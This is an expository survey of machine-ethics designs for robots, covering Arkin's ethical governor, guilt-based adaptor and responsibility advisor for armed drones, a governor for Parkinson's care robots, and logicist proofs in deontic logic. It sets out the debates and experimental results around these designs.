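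Arkin cited a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office as evidence about human conduct. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or unnecessarily damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of respondents thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Asked whether they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

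These figures support part of the argument, since they show that many soldiers know the rules and break them or would tolerate violations by others. A governor could prevent that kind of failure. But the figures give little indication of how often soldiers mistake civilians for combatants, the error Sharkey expected from robots. A robot that never feels anger could still kill more civilians than an angry soldier if it recognised them less reliably. To show that robots do better, Arkin would need error rates for robots and soldiers in comparable situations, and neither side offered any.

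Sharkey pointed out that Arkin wrote about robots behaving more ethically than soldiers, not about people using robots more ethically. An army could apply the same constraints to a weapon under human control, so that a soldier and the governor would both have to approve an attack. The soldier might notice a wedding party that the perception system had mislabelled, and the governor might stop a soldier who wanted revenge. This use is compatible with Arkin's design, since his project for the Army aimed partly to warn human decision-makers. His evidence about soldiers supports this combination at least as well as it supports a robot that acts alone.

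Sharkey's other main objection was that the governor solves only the easy part of proportionality, which is reducing collateral damage by choosing the right weapon and aiming it well. The hard part is deciding whether the military advantage justifies any civilian deaths. Near a school with 200 children, he wrote, better software might mean that fifty die instead of all of them, but somebody still has to decide whether to attack. In the prototype, people make that decision, as Sharkey wanted, but they make it before the flight and for a whole class of targets, by setting a number for military necessity and a table of tolerated damage. They therefore decide without seeing the circumstances of the particular strike.

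Another objection is moral, and better statistics would not answer it. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that Arkin's standard relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist view of ethics. A robot that kills fewer civilians than soldiers do is an improvement if only the number of deaths matters. But if each attacker has a duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, a lower average does not excuse an attack by a machine that cannot do so. Sparrow accepts that limiting robots to narrow domains could make this distinction much easier. A robot might work in a stretch of sea that only warships enter, for example, although a governor would add little where there are so few civilians to protect.

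People outside this debate also seem to want robots to behave better than soldiers. In an online survey for Arkin's Army project, 66% of participants favoured higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. Military personnel and policymakers were more likely than the public or roboticists to favour the same standards for both. The typical participant was a young Western man who liked technology and robots, and only 11% were women, so the percentages may not hold for the general population.

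### Military adoption

There is no public record of any armed force fielding an ethical governor by 2026, though a secret programme could exist. Arkin's Army project ended with prototypes in simulation, and *Machine Ethics* notes that his governor was never tested on real robots. In 2025, Winfield said there were no ethical robots in real-world use. Research on governors has continued, and a neuro-symbolic version, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, appeared in 2026.

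The closest thing in military use is software for estimating collateral damage, such as "bugsplat", which Sharkey says the US military was already using in 2012. It does part of what the governor's proportionality search does, but a person decides whether to attack. All the armed robots in use at that time had a human in control of lethal force. This may be one reason nobody installed a governor, since an automatic check is an additional safeguard when a human already reviews every attack, but the only one on a robot that attacks on its own.

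A US defence advisory board also advised against the idea in a report that discusses Arkin's work and that Sharkey quotes. It concluded that treating uncrewed systems as if they could reason about morality distracts from designing good rules of engagement and making sure that people use the machines ethically. This criticism is not entirely fair to the governor, which only applies rules of engagement that people have written. But the board did identify a risk that commanders will pay less attention to the rules once they believe the robot will follow them.

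### A governor for Parkinson's patients and their caregivers

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argued that robots in eldercare and childcare also need ways to enforce moral standards. Their laboratory's first application of this kind was a robot that sits with a Parkinson's patient and their caregiver.

Parkinson's disease gradually reduces muscle control, and many patients develop a blank expression, known as facial masking, that hides what they feel. *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) reports that even experienced caregivers see these patients as more depressed, less extroverted and less mentally capable than patients without masking. The robot it describes is meant to protect the patient's dignity when the relationship with the caregiver is strained.

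Shim and Arkin (2015), in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, kept the evidence generator and the blackboard of the military governor, which checks what its own robot is about to do and can stop it. Their intervening governor instead monitors the patient and caregiver and makes the robot act if either breaks a rule. Otherwise, the robot stays out of the conversation. This partly solves the problem that a veto alone cannot prevent harm from inaction, because each rule now has an extra field that triggers a response. However, the robot can respond only with words and gestures, and only to situations on its list.

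There are six rules, four of them prohibitions and two obligations:

| Rule | Type | When it fires | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays well above its usual volume for a set time | Say "Let's calm down now" |
| Foul language | Prohibition | The patient uses more than a set number of foul words | The same |
| Interrupting | Prohibition | The patient talks over the caregiver, except with sounds of agreement such as "uh-huh" | The same |
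| Quiet | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays below a set volume for too long | Ask whether the patient feels bad, or tell a joke |
| Staying | Obligation | The patient's seat is empty for longer than a set time | Ask the patient to come back |
| Safety | Obligation | The patient or the caregiver is at risk | Say that it is not safe and ask them to stop |

For the yelling rule, the robot sets a volume limit by measuring the patient's average volume in the first few minutes of a session and adding a margin. A pressure sensor in the seat shows whether the patient has left, and a delay prevents false alarms when the patient shifts position. For the safety rule, the robot compares the situation with a list of risks based on the patient's medical history. Shim and Arkin planned to set the volume and time limits by experiment.

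If several rules fire at once, the governor ranks them in an order an expert has chosen, with safety at the top. The robot speaks only one phrase, taken from the rule with the highest priority, but it can add gestures from the other rules if the gestures do not need the same motors. If a patient is shouting and about to take a dangerous medicine, the robot will talk about the danger and may also make a calming gesture. It also records which interventions have failed during the session so that it does not keep repeating them.

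The choice of rules is open to question. Shim and Arkin took much of their guidance on angry patients from a manual for the outpatient treatment of substance abuse, a very different setting. Apart from those on safety, the rules all concern the patient's behaviour, so a caregiver who shouts at the patient breaks none of them, even though the project began out of concern that caregivers misjudge patients. The quiet rule could also be triggered wrongly. Pettinati and Arkin describe masking as a condition that limits expression in every nonverbal channel, so a contented patient may seem withdrawn to the robot as well as to the caregiver.

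### How older people judged the mediator

An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules first. The expert wanted safety to take priority over everything else, thought the robot should take more account of each patient's diagnosis, and warned that some of its phrases might seem to blame patients. Shim and Arkin changed the rules and phrases in response.

In 2017 Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati put the governor into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and tested it in four acted scenes covering yelling, silence, leaving the room and safety. *Machine Ethics* says the robot could sense how loudly the patient spoke, whether the patient stood up to leave, and whether the caregiver asked the patient to take medicine. In the safety scene, the robot might warn the caregiver that the patient had reacted badly to the medicine before.

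The researchers filmed the scenes, showed them to nine older people, and then interviewed these participants with a fixed set of open questions. Meia Chita-Tegmark and Matthias Scheutz summarise the results in *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020). The participants considered the safety intervention essential and the most appropriate of the four. They disliked the other three, in which the robot seemed judgemental, commanding and critical of the patient. They would have preferred the robot to alert the caregiver discreetly and let the caregiver deal with the problem.

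Nine interviews about videos cannot show how patients would react to such a robot over months at home. Shim and Arkin originally planned to consult focus groups of Parkinson's patients and caregivers, but Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, defines the target population for the interviews only as people aged 60 or over. Even so, the participants rejected three of the four interventions, although the expert had already warned about blame and the designers had tried to remove it. The robot apparently detected the right events and responded as planned, but the participants objected to a robot telling a sick person how to behave.

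Their preference for discretion has some support from another experiment that Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe. Guy Hoffman and colleagues placed a small robot called Kip1 beside couples while they discussed something they strongly disagreed about. When the conversation became aggressive, the robot made a frightened gesture but said nothing. The couples felt as comfortable beside it as beside a robot that did not react, and some of them paused or changed the subject when it moved. Hoffman and colleagues reported no figures for its effect on the arguments, so this is only a hint that a silent signal might work better than a spoken correction.

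Pettinati and Arkin later designed another model that also monitors the caregiver. It replaces the six rules with a list of problems in the relationship, such as a caregiver who looks away or raises their voice, a patient who withdraws, or either one failing to respond to the other's feelings. If the caregiver is inattentive or aggressive, the robot tries to encourage empathy, and if the patient is very negative, it tries to lift the patient's mood. The robot deals with the most important problem first and chooses at random among several suitable responses, using weights that it updates after each choice. In 2018 they were still setting up a study to test whether a program could recognise these problems as reliably as human observers. They planned to let a robot intervene on its own after that.

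## Adjusting behaviour after harm and assigning responsibility

A strike that the governor has approved can still do more harm than predicted. When this happens, the ethical adaptor in Arkin's architecture takes weapons away from the robot. The responsibility advisor requires people to accept responsibility for the robot before it is deployed, and again if they overrule the governor.

### How the adaptor calculates guilt

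Arkin and Patrick Ulam presented a prototype of the adaptor in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). The prototype keeps a running total, which they called guilt. They chose guilt because psychologists describe it as condemning a particular act, whereas shame condemns the whole person, and because guilt can lead people to behave better afterwards.

The total can rise because an operator or another friendly soldier criticises the robot. It can also rise through the robot's own assessment. In the design that Arkin and colleagues describe, the robot estimates the casualties and the damage to civilian buildings after every weapon release, using its sensors and reports from people on the ground. The adaptor compares this estimate with the governor's prediction and adds guilt if

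d − d̂ > t

where d is the observed damage of one type, d̂ is the predicted damage, and t is the tolerance for that type. With a tolerance of zero for noncombatant casualties, one unpredicted death is enough.

The amount comes from a formula that the psychologists Smits and De Boeck devised for the probability that a person feels guilty in a given situation. Arkin and Ulam adapted it to give the quantity of guilt that robot i accrues in situation j:

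Guilt_ij = a_j(β_j − θ_i), where β_j = Σ σ_k β_jk + τ

The symbols β and τ have new meanings here. Each β_jk is a measure of one kind of harm, and σ_k is its weight. The operator can add an amount τ, and θ_i is a threshold that someone sets for the robot before the mission. The scaling factor a_j lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the mission becomes more important. The prototype used these weights:

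| Kind of harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what military necessity allows | 25 |

The designers picked these values arbitrarily, to show that the program worked. The infinite weight means that one friendly casualty disarms the robot for the rest of the mission.

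Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. When the robot's total guilt passes the threshold for a class, the adaptor deactivates that class. When the total reaches a maximum, the adaptor deactivates all weapons, and the robot can only do unarmed work such as reconnaissance.

### Two strikes by a simulated helicopter

Arkin and Ulam tested the adaptor in the MissionLab simulator with an uncrewed helicopter that patrolled between two kill zones. The helicopter carried GBU bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. They set the maximum guilt to 100 and a_j to 0.75, because the mission was of medium importance.

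In the first kill zone, the helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then found that two noncombatants had died, and the robot detected a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor calculated:

0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The excess casualties counted as 1, although two people died, because the program measured harm in levels and the result was one level worse than predicted. The total was above the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor deactivated them. In the second kill zone, the helicopter had to use a Hellfire missile, which again killed more noncombatants than predicted, and the total reached the maximum. The helicopter could then use no weapons unless the operator overrode the adaptor.

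The guilt value is closer to a measure of bad prediction than of wrongdoing. Only 1.5 of the 57.75 points come from the number of dead, and the rest come from the robot's failure to predict the harm. Deaths that the governor predicted add nothing unless a person complains, because the adaptor calculates guilt only when the damage exceeds the prediction. If the bomb in the governor's convoy scenario had killed the people in the taxi, and the governor's estimate had allowed for their deaths, the drone would have kept access to its bombs.

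The result also depends heavily on the importance of the mission. With the prototype's factor of 0.5 for a mission of high importance, the first strike would have added 38.5 points, and the helicopter could have made two such strikes without reaching the maximum. An army may want this, but a strike kills the same number of civilians however important the mission is.

### Why the value cannot fall during a mission

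Guilt can only increase until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor. Arkin and colleagues wanted a robot to become steadily less destructive if its predictions prove wrong. This makes sense, because a later successful strike does not explain why the earlier one went badly. If successful strikes reduced guilt, the helicopter could regain the use of its bombs while the fault that killed two people was still there.

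However, the adaptor does not look for the fault either. The design includes a review after the mission that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions, but Arkin and Ulam had not built it. Without that review, a robot whose guilt is reset before its next mission will repeat the mistake. The adaptor also depends on someone noticing the harm. Like the governor, it relies on the robot's own labels, so harming civilians whom the robot has mistaken for soldiers adds no guilt.

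A one-way restriction, like a veto, suits a weapon better than a care robot. If a care robot lost the use of its arms for the day after spilling hot tea, it could not help somebody who fell that afternoon.

### What the responsibility advisor asks of an operator

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a partial prototype of the advisor, which also ran in MissionLab. Before a mission, the operator goes through five steps:

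1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The advisor shows each obligation to use force in plain language, followed by related cases from the news. The operator has to accept the obligations one at a time.
4. The advisor shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these too.
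5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

In the full design, the explanations must also show how the robot establishes military necessity, decides who is a combatant, and works out a proportionate response. The people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code take responsibility for their part too.

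The operator can override the governor in either direction. One person can stop an attack without giving a reason. Communications of the ACM quotes Arkin comparing this to a big red button. Making the robot fire when the governor has refused takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The advisor shows them each rule they are about to break, with the reasons, and they must tick each one off. It then logs the override and sends a message to military lawyers and international authorities. From that point the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode the governor are responsible for what the robot does. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan added that it might be wiser to leave out the override that lets people force the robot to fire, so that it could only err by not firing.

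Both kinds of override use an exclusive-or, a logical operation that here reverses whatever the governor has decided. Taken literally, this is dangerous. Suppose an operator stops an attack, and the governor then also decides against it. If the operator's command is still active, it reverses the governor's decision and permits the attack. The two-person check ought to catch this, but separate commands for "stop" and "fire" would be safer.

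The only test Arkin and colleagues report was a feasibility check in which an experimenter played an untrained user. One mission reused the cemetery scene. Another was based on a video of an American Apache helicopter crew who shot three insurgents and then were ordered to kill the one still alive. In both cases, the advisor displayed the relevant rules. A more important experiment, testing whether people who use the advisor break fewer rules than people who do not, was still under way.

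### Sparrow's argument that nobody can be responsible

The advisor was partly an answer to Robert Sparrow, who argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, he wrote, and their families are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. War crimes trials also require someone who can be held responsible.

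Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It has its own reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. He considered three candidates for the blame:

- **The programmers.** They are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the machine might choose wrong targets, the army took on that risk. And if the machine learns from experience, its choices may no longer reflect their work. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
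- **The commanding officer.** An officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. If autonomous weapons were merely inaccurate, the same would apply. But a weapon that really chooses its own targets is outside the officer's control, and the more it chooses, the less fair it is to punish the officer.
- **The machine.** To hold it responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow assumed that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe the machine compensation if it turned out to be innocent. An army with such machines would have to care about losing them as it does about losing soldiers, which defeats the purpose of building them.

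He compared the robots to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them but are too young to be held responsible. He concluded that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

In the online survey that Arkin ran for the Army, participants blamed robots less than any other party, but 40% still considered an autonomous robot significantly or very significantly responsible for its lethal errors. Participants blamed the designer 31% less when a soldier was controlling the robot. People with military experience assigned the least blame overall.

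### How far the advisor answers Sparrow

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan replied that the problem is solvable if people accept responsibility openly at every step, though they thought it naive to expect the advisor to settle every case. They pointed out that armies already use cruise missiles and automatic ship defences, which few people consider unethical, and that Sparrow had overlooked the possibility of building the laws of war into the robot. Their ethical components avoided the kind of machine learning that makes a program hard to inspect, and any changes to the rules would be made between missions and explained to the operator. Since people could read everything encoded in the robot about right and wrong, responsibility would return to those who designed, deployed and commanded it.

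This is a good reply for the robot they described. Sparrow accepted that existing weapons raise no new problem of responsibility, and a drone that follows a fixed list of rules is closer to a cruise missile than to his vengeful aircraft. But the reply covers only the rules, not the perception system, which today would almost certainly be a trained neural network. An operator can read every rule, type their name and still not know which civilians the network tends to mistake for fighters.

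A signature means that an operator knows the rules, but Sparrow's complaint was about control. The advisor could narrow the gap by reporting how often the recogniser had been wrong in similar places. An operator who knew that it mislabelled one civilian in ten and sent the drone anyway would have chosen that risk, and it seems fair to hold them responsible for the choice. It would be much less fair if nobody had reason to expect the error, or if refusing to sign would have ended the operator's career.

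Criminal law is stricter still. Human Rights Watch (2015) notes that commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it, which would let most commanders of autonomous weapons escape liability. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court has refused to treat foreseeing a risk and accepting it as enough, and accepting a risk is roughly what the operator does in the advisor's last step.

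The advisor is therefore most useful when two people override a prohibition, because the log would be strong evidence that they knew what they were doing. But in those cases there is little doubt about who was responsible anyway. When the robot kills the wrong people by mistake, the log records only who sent it. Investigators would also need to know what the robot had sensed and decided, and Winfield has proposed fitting robots with a recorder, the "ethical black box", for this purpose.

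Sparrow later shifted his case, in *Robots and respect*, towards the claim that autonomous weapons express disrespect for the people they target. A reply in the same journal rejected this on grounds similar to Arkin's, arguing that such weapons are not really morally different in this respect from those armies already accept.

### Mechanical Conscience

The adaptor adds up harm over a mission, but it reacts only after a weapon has done damage. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a running total of deviations for any kind of machine or rule. They object that ethical governors judge one action at a time, and can therefore miss small deviations that are each tolerable but unacceptable together.

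Each norm i has a function φ_i, which is zero or positive when the machine satisfies the norm and negative when it violates it. The deviation at time t is the weighted sum of the violations:

D_t = Σ α_i max(0, −φ_i)

Mechanical guilt is the discounted sum of these deviations up to time T:

G_T = Σ γ^t D_t, for t = 0 to T

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Like the adaptor's total, G_T can never fall, since no deviation is negative. If γ is below 1, later violations count for less than earlier ones. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts for about 37% of the same violation at the start, which seems a strange way to audit a machine that has been getting worse.

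A filter between the controller and the motors corrects each proposed action. It chooses the action u that minimises

‖u − u_base‖² + ηΨ

where u_base is the proposed action, Ψ is the deviation that u would cause, and η sets how strongly the filter enforces the norms. Suppose the tea robot's controller proposes driving at 1 metre per second near a person, where the limit is 0.5. With a weight of 1 and η = 0.4, the filter slows the robot only to 0.8, because slowing it further would cost more in departure from the plan than it saved in deviation. With η = 1, it slows the robot to 0.5. An ethical governor with the same limit would not bargain in this way.

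The filter also does not use mechanical guilt. Its correction depends on the current situation and the proposed action, so a robot that has been speeding all morning gets the same correction as one that has just started speeding. A version that plans ahead adds up predicted deviations, but not past ones. Mechanical guilt is a number for human overseers to monitor, whereas the adaptor's guilt value disarms the robot. Tightening the filter as G_T rises would combine the two ideas, but Batzorig and colleagues' formulas do not do this.

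Their main test was a simulation of four agents that moved towards random goals in a shared square and were supposed to stay at least 0.15 units apart. They ran 200 episodes with each form of control:

| Control | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Mechanical guilt (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Norms for each agent separately | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
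| Norms for pairs of agents added | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| Norm against group deadlock added | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

The large improvement came from adding a rule about the distance between agents, which is to be expected because success was measured by that distance. The experiment still supports the broader point that checking each agent separately misses harm that arises from their combination. It does not test whether keeping a total over time helps, because none of the four conditions isolates that feature. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet compared their filter with an ethical governor or tried it on physical robots.

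### What these numbers share with human guilt

Arkin and colleagues state that their robot feels nothing and that "guilt" is the name of a variable. Like guilt, the variable rises when the robot causes harm it should not have caused, rises more when the harm is worse, and makes the robot more cautious afterwards. Mechanical guilt has only the first two of these features.

Guilt attracted Arkin because it is connected to a particular act, but neither number keeps that connection. Once the adaptor has added 57.75 to its total, the total does not show whether two deaths or a ruined building caused the increase, and the robot responds the same way to both. Smits and De Boeck's model also includes worrying about what one has done and wanting to make amends. In another psychological model that Arkin and colleagues discuss, guilty people avoid the person they have wronged until they get a chance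 to repair the harm, and then seek contact. The adaptor has no way to make amends, and its guilt value would not fall if it did.

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) argue that a robot's morality should grow out of values rooted in its own body and develop through its dealings with others, rather than start from a number such as Arkin's guilt value. Nothing is at stake for Arkin's helicopter when its guilt reaches 100, so by Sparrow's standard, taking away its weapons does not punish it, and the adaptor does nothing to make the machine an appropriate target for blame.

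In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin nevertheless hoped to add similar variables for compassion, empathy and remorse to robots that care for children and older people, though he warned that artificial emotions can encourage unhealthy attachment to a machine. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) introduced a three-year project on robots that use moral emotions to choose between ethical theories when the theories recommend different actions. According to a project description from Penn State, the robot would model what a person feels and select the action that best fits what that person expects.

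## Proving that an action is permitted: the logicist approach

Arkin's governor only checks its rules against a short list of true and false statements. Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute want a robot to reason far more than this before it acts. Their approach is called "logicist", an older term for artificial intelligence that works by formal logic.

### From an ethical code to a proof

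In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello propose that the people in charge of a robot first choose its ethical code. The method is neutral between moral theories, and a code can mix them, for example by setting painkiller doses on utilitarian grounds but treating mercy killing as a matter of duty. Somebody then translates the code into a deontic logic, and programmers encode the logic's rules of inference so that a computer can search for proofs. The robot does only what it can prove permissible. It must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, except when available actions tie or conflict.

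The proofs draw on three sets of formulae: the ethical code, general truths, and a description of the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of its hospital. One general truth is that if Tuesday is later than Monday and Wednesday is later than Tuesday, then Wednesday is later than Monday. If the program cannot reach a verdict, the robot stops and consults its human overseers, who continue the reasoning with an interactive proof tool. Because the overseers need to follow the proofs, Bringsjord and colleagues chose natural deduction, which resembles how mathematicians argue, over methods that suit computers but produce proofs hardly anyone can read.

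They preferred logic partly because ethicists already work by stating principles and arguing from them. They also thought proof was a better basis for trust than testing. A robot can pass every test and still fail in the next case, whereas a valid proof never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. But the premises have to be true, and if the floor plan still labels a ward as a storeroom, the robot can validly prove that it may lock the door at night.

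Another reason to translate the code into logic in 2006 was that no machine could work directly with rules in English. Some robots now receive their rules in ordinary language, so the case for logic today is that people can check a proof line by line.

### Two robots in an intensive care unit

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the method with an imagined hospital in 2020, which was then fourteen years away. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. R1 could end life support without authorisation, to provide organs for five people who will otherwise die. Robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

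There are four possible pairs of actions, and the example ranks their outcomes with symbols instead of numbers, so as not to favour utilitarianism:

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 continues life support | Best (+!!) | Bad (−) |
| R1 ends life support | Very bad (−!) | Worst (−!!) |

The logic has one operator for "this robot sees to it that" and another for "this robot ought to see to it that". Standard deontic logic has only "it ought to be the case that", which leaves open who has to act. For each of four rival codes, the overseers ask the program whether the best outcome follows:

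| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | No |
| J* | Everything in J, and R2 delays the drug | No |
| O* | Everything in O, and R1 does not end life support | Yes |

The proof for O* is short. O* keeps O's obligation for R2 to give the drug on time and adds one for R1 to continue life support. If both robots meet their obligations, the best outcome follows from the ranking. That outcome can't be proved from J or O, for different reasons. J rules it out by obliging R1 to end life support. O is compatible with it but has no rule for R1, so nobody can prove that R1 will behave well.

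One premise of the proof is that the robots meet their obligations, and a human overseer has to help establish that these obligations are of the strict kind the premise covers. More importantly, the ranking of outcomes settles the choice of code before the program starts. This ranking leaves out the five people who need organs. A supporter of J would rank their survival above the death of one patient, and the same program would then favour J. The method can show which code leads to a given result, but the overseers have to decide which result they want.

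The example is easy to reproduce. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) formalises it in standard deontic logic, with slightly different formulae for the outcomes.

### When somebody has already broken a rule

Bringsjord and colleagues named a harder problem themselves. Their robots might never break a rule, but the people around them will, and standard deontic logic copes badly with this. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed why in 1963. In their version of his example, a surgeon named Jones is supposed to operate:

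1. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. It ought to be that if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient that he is going to.
3. If Jones does not perform the surgery, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
4. Jones does not perform the surgery.

All four statements could easily be true together. But in standard deontic logic, 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. One of the logic's axioms rules out having both duties, so the four statements lead to a contradiction. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that relied on standard deontic logic could prove any action permissible because a surgeon had missed an operation.

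### Knowledge, belief and the owner of the knife

A robot also has to reason about what people know and believe. It matters, for example, whether the woman walking to the stove knows that it is hot. Ordinary first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, fails here. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show this with a murder. A detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. The owner of the knife is Moe, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary first-order predicate, the proof runs as follows:

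1. Knows(detective, Killer(owner(knife))) (given)
2. not Knows(detective, Killer(Moe)) (given)
3. Moe = owner(knife) (given)
4. Knows(detective, Killer(Moe)) (from 1 and 3)
5. Contradiction (from 2 and 4)

The mistake is in line 4. In first-order logic, you can always replace one name for a thing with another, but this isn't valid in a statement about what someone knows, because the person may not realise that both names refer to the same thing.

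The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) is a logic designed to avoid this mistake. Its core, the event calculus, describes how events start and end states of affairs, such as a stove being hot. DCEC adds operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires, intends and says at a given time. For instance, K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows at time t that φ is true. The obligation operator, O(a, t, φ, χ), means that agent a ought at time t to bring about χ if φ holds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that DCEC avoids Chisholm's contradiction and others like it because every duty comes with a condition. Under a further rule, a robot intends to do its duty if it believes that it is in a certain situation and has a duty there, and it really does have that duty.

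A program called ShadowProver searches for proofs in DCEC. It replaces every statement about knowledge, belief or duty with a single new symbol, called its shadow, and passes the result to a fast first-order prover. In the murder example, line 1 might become A and line 2 "not B". The fact that Moe owns the knife no longer affects either line, so no contradiction follows. If the first-order prover fails, ShadowProver applies DCEC's own rules to derive more statements and tries again. It stops when it finds a proof or the rules produce nothing new.

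### The doctrine of double effect, clause by clause

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used DCEC to automate the doctrine of double effect, under which a harmful side effect can be permissible if it is neither intended nor a means to the good, and the good outweighs it. They split the doctrine into clauses that a program can test separately:

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| F1 | The action is not forbidden |
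| F2 | The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a threshold, γ |
| F3a | The agent intends at least one good effect, and F2 still holds without the other good effects |
| F3b | The agent intends none of the bad effects |
| F4 | The bad effects are not a means to the good ones |
| F5 | The agent would rather not be in this situation, and the action is unavoidable |

The program tests F1 to F4. F5 needs reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances, which is hard to compute, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it for later.

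Two of their formulae do not match the text around them. The preprint gives this test for F1:

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

Here Γ is everything in the knowledge base, σ is the situation, α is the action, and ⊬ means "does not prove". Read literally, the formula lets α pass if the robot cannot prove that α is not forbidden. A provably forbidden action would therefore pass, as long as the knowledge base is consistent, and a provably permissible one would fail.

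One symbol must be wrong, but there are two ways to correct it. Removing the first ¬ gives a weaker test, under which the robot may act if it finds no proof that the action is forbidden. Replacing ⊬ with ⊢ ("proves") gives a stronger test, under which the robot may act only if it can prove that the action is not forbidden. The wording of the clause fits the weaker test, while the 2006 method and a list of requirements later in the same paper fit the stronger one. The tests give different results when the code has no rule about an action. If no rule covers lifting a person out of a bath, for example, a care robot may do it only under the weaker test.

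The other faulty formula defines a means. According to the text, an effect f is a means to a later effect g if g no longer happens once the program removes every formula that mentions the things involved in f. For example, a flying stone is a means to a broken window because, without the stone, the window stays whole. The paper defines ⊗(Γ, f), in slightly simplified notation, as the formulae that remain after this removal. But the test then uses Γ − ⊗(Γ, f), which is the set of formulae that the program should have removed. The conference version by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord appears to have the same form. They clearly meant the definition in the text, and their published results agree with it.

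### Two trolley cases by hand

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on two well-known dilemmas. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the push case, the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which will stop the trolley but kill P3.

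A death counts as −1, everything else counts as 0, and γ is 0.5. If the agent does nothing, two people die, for a total of −2. Either action leads to one death, for a total of −1. The gain is −1 − (−2) = 1, which is above γ, so both actions pass F2. Killing one person to save one other would have a gain of 0 and fail.

The printed formula is more complicated, because it adds up the value of each state at every moment up to a time horizon, H. An early death therefore counts for more than a late one. The trolley moves one position per moment and would reach P1 at moment 4 and P2 at moment 5. A diverted trolley reaches P3 at moment 6, while a pushed P3 dies at moment 3. With H = 10, and with the two prevented deaths counted as gains, switching gains 8 and pushing gains 5. With H = 5, pushing gains nothing and fails F2 for a reason unrelated to the doctrine, so the choice of horizon can change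 the verdict.

Both actions also pass F1 and F3. Nothing in the knowledge base forbids either of them. The knowledge base contains a duty to save P1 and P2, from which the program derives an intention to save them, but the program cannot derive an intention to kill P3.

Only F4 separates the cases. If P3 is removed from the switch case, the diverted trolley still misses P1 and P2, so P3's death is a side effect. If P3 is removed from the push case, nothing stops the trolley and both of them die, so P3's death is a means. The program approves switching and rejects pushing, with these run times:

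| Case | Formulae | Simulating no action | Simulating the action | Testing F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 s | 1.116 s | 0.49 s |
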